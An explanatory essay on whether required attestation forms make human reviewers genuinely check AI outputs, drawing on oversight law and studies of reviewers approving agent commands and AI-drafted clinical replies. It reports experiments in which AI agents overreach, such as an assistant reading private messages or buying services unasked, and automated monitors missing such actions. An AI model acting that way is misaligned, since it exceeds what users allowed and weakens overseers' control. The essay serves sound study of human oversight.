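# Whether required attestation questions make human reviewers evaluate AI outputs

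## What a reviewer's attestation is supposed to show

Organisations that use AI to write text or recommend decisions often have a person review each output before anyone acts on it, and many give the reviewer a form to complete. A *structured attestation* is a form with a fixed set of questions or statements about an AI output, which the reviewer answers and vouches for. The attestation is *forced* if the output cannot go forward until the reviewer has answered every question. Organisations adopt these forms hoping that reviewers who must answer will examine the output first. But reviewers may also learn to answer without examining it, leaving the organisation with a record of checks that nobody made.

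Take an invented clinic. Patients write in with questions, an AI system drafts the replies, and each reviewer, a nurse or a doctor, gets 100 drafts a day. Three of the 100 are seriously wrong. One might tell a patient to stay on a dose that the doctor halved last week. The numbers are as invented as the clinic, and nobody should read the 3% as an estimate of how often real systems err. Before a reply goes out, the reviewer has to tick yes or no beside five statements:

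1. I have read the draft.
2. It is accurate.
3. It fits the patient's record.
4. It is safe to send.
5. I take responsibility.

Five yeses send the reply.

"I take responsibility" is an odd item in that list because, unlike "it is accurate", it becomes true when the nurse ticks it. The clinic uses the form both to establish who is responsible if a reply harms a patient and to show that someone checked the reply. But the form can assign responsibility without showing that anyone checked. A nurse who ticks all five boxes in two seconds is as responsible for the reply as one who opened the patient's record and compared the dose. People may take more care when they know they will be blamed for any harm, but showing this requires evidence from outside the form.

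There is a decent case for asking reviewers fixed questions. The consultancy BCG argues that reviewers without a structured rubric rely on hunches, and it recommends giving them a step-by-step guide to what they should look for. The clinic's third statement partly does this, since it mentions the record, where the wrong dose would show up. But BCG means a procedure for reaching a verdict, and reviewers only give their verdict on the clinic's form. The form could also have included a field for the current dose.

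### Where organisations ask for a sign-off

The clinic has many real counterparts. Doctors sign visit notes that an AI scribe has drafted from a recording of the consultation, and they approve AI-drafted messages to patients, as the clinic's reviewers do. Health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed physician or another qualified health professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. Some judges began requiring a separate certificate about AI after lawyers filed briefs in 2023 citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

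AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and use other software along the way, stop to ask their users for permission to continue. This means that people who never thought of themselves as reviewers now have to sign off on AI actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these users are trying to get a job done while also overseeing the agent that does it. Users approve one prompt after another to keep the agent running, and many stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Human approval is still in demand despite this problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, list human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

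People are also paid to approve and rank model answers. Developers use those judgements to train the next model, so a careless tick does its damage later. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight.

The stakes for the person who signs vary a lot across these settings. A lawyer can face sanctions over a bad filing, while a rater who clicks through answers risks little more than losing the contract. In every setting, though, somebody further along treats the approval as a sign that the output is sound. Mitchell and colleagues warn against that inference, writing that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight".

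### What the law asks for

European and British law both demand human review of some automated systems, and a signature alone satisfies neither.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. A ticked box doesn't show that a reviewer can do any of these things. The closest the article comes to a sign-off is a rule for remote biometric identification, which requires people to verify a match as well as confirm it. Nobody may act on a match unless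 it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons".

None of this is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites late technical standards as one reason for the changes. The National Law Review puts the new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems at 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and the law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Even then, the rules may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that a duty to make people aware of over-reliance is easy to enforce, and they object that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working context that cause over-reliance.

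Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies have a reason to put a person somewhere in the process, because a decision that a human really makes falls outside the article. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this loophole in guidelines adopted in 2017, which require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review" (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

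Regulators enforce Article 22. On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. Uber has appealed. The Dutch authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case does not settle how much checking a human reviewer would have had to do.

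The British regulator, the ICO, has been more specific. Since a change in February 2026, UK law has allowed significant decisions to be automated in most cases, with safeguards. It counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's March draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes what makes involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. Every decision needs this review before it takes effect, so spot checks don't count. In November, the ICO (2026) said a fuller code of practice was still to come.

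The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports the regulator's findings on employers' recruitment tools, clearly shows how a click can fail this test. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, since a hiring manager made the selection. In one case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all. The manager studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one, so the same manager using the same tool on the same day was meaningfully involved for some candidates and not for others.

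The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. A compliance department might understandably use an attestation form to produce that record, but the form doesn't ensure that the record is true. A reply from the clinic about parking would not fall under these rules, but one that turns a patient away from treatment might well count as a significant decision, since the ICO lists access to medical interventions among the things to consider.

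### When an approval carries information

The legal term "meaningful" doesn't tell the clinic how to recognise a meaningful approval. A stricter definition starts from *evaluation*, which is checking that makes the reviewer's answer depend on whether the output is right. An approval is then meaningful only if the reviewer is more likely to approve a sound draft than a faulty one.

Two numbers describe how far that holds. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer flags. Write *p* for the share of drafts that are faulty to begin with, *c* for the catch rate and *a* for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an approved draft is faulty:

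P(faulty | approved) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The numerator is the faulty drafts the reviewer approves, and the denominator is all the drafts the reviewer approves. If *c* equals *a*, the reviewer's terms cancel and the risk is *p*, so the clinic has learned nothing from the review about the drafts it sends. The risk falls below *p* only when *c* is larger than *a*.

At the clinic, 3 of the 100 drafts in a day are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, so the risk among approved drafts stays at 3%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones approves, on average, 0.6 faulty drafts and about 92 sound ones a day, which lowers the risk to about 0.65%.

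| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty replies sent per day | Risk among approved drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 3 | 3% |
| Flags 7% at random | 7% | 7% | 2.8 | 3% |
| Catches half | 50% | 5% | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| Catches most | 80% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.65% |

The random flagger sends back about seven drafts a day, almost as many as the reviewer who catches most of the errors, so the two would look equally diligent to a manager who counts rejections. But the random flagger's approvals are no evidence that a draft is sound. The good reviewer is wrong about two flags in every three because sound drafts are so much more common than faulty ones. A manager who judged reviewers by how often their objections held up could easily conclude that the good reviewer was fussy.

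A review can also increase the risk that an approved draft is faulty. Suppose the faulty drafts read more smoothly than the sound ones, and a reviewer who flags whatever reads badly flags 10% of the sound drafts and 2% of the faulty ones. The risk among approved drafts then rises to about 3.3%. This is an extreme case, but Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI answer was accurate.

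The clinic's completed forms show none of this. Every approved draft has the same five yeses, no matter who reviewed it or how. Someone who approves every draft without opening any records would still be right 97 times in 100 that the draft has no serious error. So when errors are rare, a true statement on the form is poor evidence that the reviewer evaluated the draft. The clinic can calculate a catch rate only if it finds out some other way which drafts were faulty.

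Showing that a form makes people evaluate also requires knowing what the same reviewer catches without it. A careful nurse might find 80% of the errors with or without the form, in which case it only adds a signature and takes up time. A form makes people evaluate only if the gap between their catch rate and false-alarm rate is wider with it than without it. Good reviewing in a clinic that uses a form doesn't show that the form widened this gap.

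An approval can lose its meaning in two different ways. One is *ritual compliance*, which is completing the form without doing the checks it describes. The reviewer may not intend to deceive anyone and may only be doing what survey researchers call satisficing, giving an answer that is good enough to move on. The other is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. A reviewer with this bias may read every word of the draft, find the dose plausible because the draft states it so plainly, and tick all five boxes in good faith without opening the record.

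## Why reviewers miss errors when they only have to approve

Suppose a nurse approves an AI-drafted reply that keeps a patient on the old dose. The nurse may not have checked the dose, either skimming the draft or reading it without opening the record. Or the nurse may have checked but been unable to tell it was wrong, for example because the doctor halved the dose over the phone and the record still shows the old one. The nurse may also have noticed the problem and sent the reply anyway, guessing that the AI had found a newer entry or not wanting to hold up the queue.

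A question on the form can help most when reviewers miss errors because they don't look. A nurse who has to enter the current dose has a reason to open the record, though they could also copy the number from the draft. If the record is out of date, a question can't add the missing fact, but it can send the reviewer to the right place to find it. A nurse with a doubt may raise it if the form asks, but only if raising it seems worth the trouble.

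An attestation form has to help reviewers catch more errors than they do when they only have to approve. Much of the evidence on how many they catch without a form comes from people supervising AI agents.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

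Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped six commands that auto mode let through, so adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The other 110 got past both.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but it can't be the main reason they missed so many, because they were already missing about five in six near the start. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly all along.

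People's own accounts of how they handle these prompts are only somewhat more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

Skipping the check can be a sensible response to the volume of work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff now run so many agents that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything the agents produce.

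The 13.6% may partly reflect the artificial environment, where testers had little to lose. Some of the 910 who approved may have recognised the command and thought nothing of theirs could break. But they were paid and knew someone was judging their work, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, and without that false-alarm rate nobody can work out how reliably an approval indicated a safe command.

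Anthropic also makes the product that won the comparison, and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode beats asking people to approve actions one after another, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The automated check did worse in an earlier Anthropic test, described in March 2026 in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

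### Why users approve commands and reject plans

Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is only limited evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The figure also puts a rough upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because users who reject 3% of all prompts can't be rejecting much more than 3% of the safe ones.

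If the clinic's reviewers only had to approve drafts and caught errors at the testers' rate of 13.6%, the risk that an approved draft is faulty would fall from 3% to about 2.7%. This is only an illustration, because the 3% and the 13.6% come from different people doing different work, but 2.7% is far above the 0.65% that a good reviewer achieves.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions that an agent runs on the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

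The same users are much more likely to reject a plan than a command prompt, and they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. This rules out the idea that people can't bring themselves to refuse a machine. It doesn't show that a better question produces a better reviewer, because plans and command prompts differ in more than format. A plan covers a larger piece of work, and the user can compare it with what they had in mind. Someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the rejected plans contained a mistake, so the clinic can't use the 39% to judge how often reviewers catch mistakes.

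### When looking is not enough

Someone who reads a permission prompt carefully may still be unable to tell what it permits. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide (a report could count under both).

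In those 31 reports, the problem is that prompts show the command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports come from people who publicly reported a problem, so they can't show how often uninformative prompts cause harm in ordinary use. But they do suggest why users might stop reading prompts that don't help them judge what they are approving.

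Evidence from a browser game suggests that reviewers miss more threats when the commands look harmless. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some were threats. Players missed only 12% of the blatantly destructive commands. The threat they missed most often, 65% of the time, was a harmless-looking shortcut that ran a hidden script and sent data to an outside server, even though the log just above the prompt showed the script's contents.

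People do better when the prompt describes the action in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. Together they approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they faced, or 40%.

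Even that may overstate how much they missed. Thirty of the 96 approvals were for a single action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would probably welcome from an assistant. The group approved about a third of the other overreaching actions and 94% of the actions the task required, so their approvals were informative. Overreach made up 39% of what the assistant attempted but about 21% of what this group approved.

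Another group of 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions. Some of the difference from the 40% may reflect who was left to ask, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. Yan also recruited some people into this group alone, after the random assignment had ended. Still, asking people to commit in advance to being careful did not make them stricter when the assistant asked for approval, and they felt as much in control as everyone else.

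The study closest to clinical practice is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the method and results. Twenty primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the doctors fixed them before sending.

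On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The doctors were qualified and could rewrite any sentence, which is more than the clinic's form requires of its reviewers. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because a reply that leaves out a warning has no wrong sentence to notice. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

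Doctors and nurses don't accept everything an AI writes for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals in a large New York health system, where overall use of the drafts was only 19.4%. A professional who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors, but low use is little reassurance, because people ignore drafts for many reasons, including tone and length, and the errors that matter are in the drafts they keep.

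### Going along with the machine

Some reviewers form their own view and then give it up. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of expert work with an AI agent. Fifty professional analysts analysed data and recommended a policy. At four points they had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many of them changed their minds to do so. Among analysts who had already taken a side, which method the agent favoured shifted the rate of switching by 53 percentage points.

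Neither option was wrong, so the analysts did not miss any errors by agreeing, and some of them may have heard a good argument. But when they were later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points and only 15% mentioned the agent. This should worry anyone designing a form, because a clinic that adds a box for "why is this reply correct?" could easily get nurses repeating the AI's reasoning.

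There is less evidence about reviewers who notice an error but approve the output anyway. The approval studies recorded what people clicked, so a tester who noticed the dangerous command and approved it left the same record as one who never read it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people immediately afterwards what they had seen.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The catch rates in these studies vary widely, and so does the share of items that were faulty.

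| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Share that was faulty | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | Commands from a coding agent | One command per session | 14% |
| Doctors in the Biro study | AI-drafted replies to patients | 22% | 33% |
| Yan's group approving every action | An assistant's everyday actions | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters's players | Commands in a game | 34% | 66% |

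People caught the least where faults were rarest. The studies in the table differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the reason, but psychologists have tested the effect of rarity by itself.

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only one screen in a hundred did. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*. Later experiments traced it to two habits. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a find. The second habit also produces fewer false alarms, so a reviewer who has it can look decisive while missing more errors.

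The effect largely vanished when Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, which suggested that people had been pressing "no" too fast and realized their mistake. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the effect persisted despite the chance to correct when they used harder images, similar to airport baggage scans.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the cases they read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

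Reading a draft for any kind of error is a different task from scanning an image for a tumour, so the effect might be larger or smaller. But the clinic has the conditions that produce it, since faulty drafts are rare and nobody tells the nurse afterwards which ones were faulty.

The doctors' catch rate of one-third is therefore probably higher than the clinic should expect, since more than a fifth of the doctors' drafts were faulty. With a one-third catch rate, a nurse who only has to approve drafts would catch one faulty draft a day and send two. At the testers' rate, the nurse would catch one every two or three days.

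If a better AI got only one draft in 1,000 seriously wrong, a nurse would see a faulty draft about every ten working days. Far fewer patients would get a bad reply, but the nurse would probably catch a smaller share of the bad drafts.

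## What survey research predicts when people must answer

The clinic's form requires five answers, while a permission prompt requires one click. Survey researchers have studied for decades how people behave when they must answer a list of questions, and much of what they found is discouraging for the clinic.

### Four steps to an answer

A careful answer takes four steps. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) argued that people work out what a question is about, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use these to reach a judgement, and then turn the judgement into an answer.

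Answering a question of fact takes the same steps. For the clinic's third statement, "It fits the patient's record", the nurse has to decide whether "record" means the medication list or the whole history, find the relevant entry, compare it with the draft, and choose yes or no. The second step takes longer here than in a survey, because a survey respondent searches their own memory for a few seconds, while the nurse has to open another screen and read it. A busy nurse therefore has the most reason to skip this step, although it is the one that would reveal the wrong dose.

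In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick proposed that people satisfice when they don't want to do all this work. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, describe two degrees of satisficing. In the weak form, people take all four steps carelessly and give the first answer that seems acceptable. In the strong form, they skip retrieval and judgement and look to the wording of the question for an answer that is easy to pick and defend. If they find no hint there, they choose arbitrarily.

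A nurse who satisfices weakly opens the record, sees that the patient takes the drug, and ticks yes without reading as far as the new dose. A nurse who satisfices strongly reads "It fits the patient's record", sees that nobody will query a yes, and ticks it without opening the record. Although their forms are identical, a question that names the dose might be enough to make the first nurse check it, while the second needs a reason to open the record.

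In Krosnick's theory, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as people's ability and motivation increase. Distractions add to difficulty, and ability includes practice at thinking about the topic. Motivation depends partly on whether people believe their answers will have useful consequences, and it drops as they tire. Krosnick and Presser also mention that people who fill in a questionnaire because they have to may agree to answer without caring about the quality of their answers. A forced attestation puts every reviewer in that position. Blocking the draft until the reviewer ticks all five boxes guarantees the fourth step but not the other three.

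### The shortcuts people take

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers detect it by asking people whether they agree with opposing statements about the same issue. Someone who agrees both that individuals are mainly to blame for crime and that social conditions are mainly to blame has probably not thought hard about either statement.

Krosnick and Presser estimate the effect of people's tendency to agree at about 10%, based on three sets of studies. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven others, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In another eight, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when they had to pick between two views.

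Most of these questions were about opinions, but the tendency to say yes also affects questions of fact. People are much more likely to answer a yes/no factual question correctly when the correct answer is yes. At the clinic, this tendency causes mistakes on the three faulty drafts, where the correct answer is no. But a 10% effect is too small to explain why the doctors in the Biro simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If nurses miss errors at that rate, agreeableness is probably a minor reason, and failing to look anything up is a more likely explanation.

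*Straightlining*, or giving the same answer to every item in a list, is easy to spot but hard to interpret. In *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?*, a study of ten large Dutch surveys, Bais, Schouten and Toepoel (2022) note that someone who picks the first option five times in a row may mean it. Among respondents aged 65 to 74, they found straightlining about 10% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 2% in one survey to 36% in another. The rate of acquiescence, or answering yes, was 47% in the same age group, but this should not be read as the size of a bias because they could not separate habitual yeses from honest ones.

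The clinic has the same problem in an extreme form. A survey company can flag respondents who give the same answer to every question, but a nurse who has read a sound draft should answer yes to all five. If the clinic flagged identical answers, it would flag its best reviewers nearly every time they approved a good reply.

People who satisfice also tend to pick the first acceptable option. They favour options near the top of a list when they read it, and usually the last when they hear it read aloud. Some studies found no such effect, but nearly all of those that found one found it in these directions. Krosnick and Presser suggest that people consider the first plausible option, find one or two reasons in its favour, and give later options less thought. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. In the Dutch surveys, people aged 65 to 74 chose an early option 33% of the time, with a range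 of 17% to 68% between surveys, but again, some of those choices were their true answers.

A yes-or-no form leaves little room for this shortcut, but the AI's draft leaves more because it is the first plausible answer to the patient's question that the nurse sees. Surveys sometimes do something similar by showing respondents their previous answers. In *Position*, a paper on what survey methods could teach people who collect training data, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) report that these respondents tend to say the old answer still applies. A nurse may respond the same way to a draft that repeats last month's dose.

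A "don't know" option lets people avoid forming a view. Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer it, and the evidence against offering it is the field's best support for forced answers. Krosnick and Presser describe a study by Gilljam and Granberg that asked three questions about building nuclear power plants. The first offered a "don't know" option, and 15% of people took it. The next two did not, and only 3% and 4% failed to give an opinion. Most of the people who had said "don't know" evidently had an opinion, and their later answers helped predict how they voted in a referendum months later. Pollsters have likewise predicted elections more accurately by pressing undecided voters to say which way they leaned.

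Pressing people for an answer worked in those studies because they could remember it with a little effort. A nurse who hasn't opened the record can only guess at the current dose. But a required question might prompt nurses to report something odd they noticed while reading. Requiring an answer should therefore help more with doubts a reviewer already has than with errors the reviewer never looked for.

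The clinic's form has no "don't know" option, and adding one might make little difference. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which half the people labelling tweets could choose "don't know". Fewer than 3% did, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same.

### Whether the habit belongs to the person or the form

Psychologists studied such habits long before anyone called them satisficing. In 1946 Lee Cronbach defined a *response set* as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer test items differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* lists the kinds researchers had found by the 1960s. Besides acquiescence, they include guessing when in doubt, preferring speed to accuracy, choosing the middle of a scale, and giving the answer that looks good.

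Cronbach also worked out how acquiescence affects a true-false exam. According to Messick, people acquiesce mainly when they are unsure. A weak student who answers "true" when in doubt will get the true items right by luck, so those items do little to separate weak students from strong ones. The same habit produces mistakes on the false items, so a teacher learns more from them about who knows the material. For the same reason, the clinic could learn more about its nurses from the three faulty drafts a day than from the 97 sound ones.

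Krosnick and Presser reject the idea that some people simply have acquiescent personalities, because acquiescence also increases with fatigue and with the difficulty of the question. If it were a fixed trait, the clinic could look for nurses who don't have it. There is some evidence for a trait, since people's tendency to acquiesce at one time correlates with their tendency a month later at about 0.75, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same rank. The correlation is 0.67 after four months and 0.35 after four years.

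The Dutch research, which Statistics Canada published in its journal, is also evidence against a fixed tendency to take shortcuts. Bais and colleagues followed one panel of respondents through ten surveys between June 2012 and December 2013 and recorded eight kinds of suspect answering, including all the shortcuts above. They used age and education as rough stand-ins for cognitive ability. No age or education group showed any of the eight consistently across the surveys. Groups that took a shortcut more than others in one survey often took it less in the next. Bais and colleagues conclude that the survey and its items may matter more than the respondent's ability.

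That study compared groups, though, and individuals could still be consistent even if their group isn't. The same researchers had studied individuals earlier, in *Investigating Response Patterns across Surveys* (Bais, Schouten and Toepoel, 2020), and found signs of consistency mainly in speed, whether fast or slow, and in refusals to answer. So the clinic probably can't solve its problem by hiring older nurses or nurses with more degrees, but it may well find that a nurse who rushes through one form also rushes through the next.

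### Are reviewers like survey respondents?

Survey respondents usually answer questions about themselves, for strangers, with little at stake. A nurse reviewing AI output is paid, has clinical training, may be liable for a harmful reply, and answers questions that mostly have correct answers. Any of these differences could weaken the comparison.

Pay alone doesn't seem to make reviewers much more careful. Anthropic paid its testers, and they still approved most of the dangerous commands. A salary or hourly wage is also the same whether or not the reviewer is careful.

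Training ought to help more, because people satisfice less as their ability rises. But Krosnick counts ready-made judgements about the topic as part of ability, and these can weaken the review. A nurse who knows the usual dose of a drug can find the draft plausible without opening the record, which a layperson could not do. The doctors in the Biro simulation had plenty of training. Clinical knowledge makes it easier to judge what is in the record, but only if the nurse opens it.

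Liability is a more serious objection, and surveys can't settle it because their respondents aren't liable for their answers. Krosnick and Presser suggest making respondents accountable by occasionally asking them to justify an answer, so they evidently expect accountability to improve answers. But the nurse's liability is rather remote. Errors are rare, so a nurse who ticks without looking will usually face no consequences and may come to feel that ticking is safe.

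Reviewers should be less suggestible than survey respondents on at least some statements, because those statements have true answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) note in *Annotation Sensitivity* that the wording and order of questions affect opinions more than facts. They should therefore affect answers to "It fits the patient's record" less than answers to "It is safe to send", which depends more on opinion. But this only helps if the nurse looks up the true answer. A nurse who never opens the record can agree that "the dose is current" without knowing whether it is, much as survey respondents can say yes to a question about a policy they don't know.

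In other respects the clinic's form is worse than a survey. Eckman and colleagues observe that surveys ask many different questions and then stop, whereas people who label data for AI systems make similar judgements over and over. The clinic's nurses are closer to labellers, because they answer the same five statements 100 times a day. That makes 500 answers a day, and by the second morning they hardly need to read the statements. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labellers flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as they went on, although its design could not show whether the cause was boredom, fatigue or something else.

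The clinic's nurses also know that yes is the acceptable answer to every statement, whereas someone who wants to satisfice on a question about nuclear power has to guess which answer will pass without comment. Answering no to "I have read the draft" is especially awkward, because it would amount to admitting that they hadn't. Giving the acceptable answer is another habit described in Messick's entry, which calls it the tendency to respond desirably.

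Unlike a survey respondent, a nurse who takes ten extra minutes keeps patients waiting, and answering no also creates more work. Krosnick and Presser say that signs that careful reporting isn't necessary reduce motivation. A manager who praises nurses for the number of replies they send gives them such a sign every day.

The net effect of these differences can't be calculated. Nurses might answer better than survey respondents because they face liability and their questions have true answers, but they might answer worse because the questions are repeated, the right answer is obvious, and they are under pressure to be quick. People who judge text for AI developers are a useful test because they also face repetition and are usually paid, but have little liability.

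### When people label text and rate AI replies

The layout of a form can change people's answers about the same material. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and nearly every tweet received three sets of labels in each layout. People wrote the tweets, so the study is evidence about forms rather than about AI outputs.

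| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

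The single screen, where people ticked whichever labels applied, produced the fewest flags of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that most developers use this layout because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two rows, people who judged all their tweets for hate speech first and offensive language second flagged fewer as offensive than people who did the reverse. They suggest that people may have been tired by the second pass.

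These results fit the theory of satisficing, but they don't show which labels were better. Nobody can look up whether a tweet is offensive, so the extra flags on separate screens could come from more thought or from a greater willingness to say yes. The direction of the effect isn't reliable either. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a single screen produced more offensive labels than two screens did, 40.0% against 35.4% or 33.8% depending on the order. It is safe to conclude that layout can move answers by several percentage points among people looking at the same text.

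People sometimes give AI replies scores that they seem to have no basis for. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored replies from AI models on a 100-point scale and sometimes scored the same reply more than once. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One person rated a chatbot's polite response to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

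Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", answers from someone who has no real preference but has to enter a number. A greeting, for example, gives a rater little to have an opinion about. In a case closer to the clinic's problem, the AI plainly failed by merely repeating the user's prompt, yet one person scored the reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues take the 47 as a sign that the person did not read carefully. The 44 cases are a selection of disagreements, so they can't show how often raters are careless.

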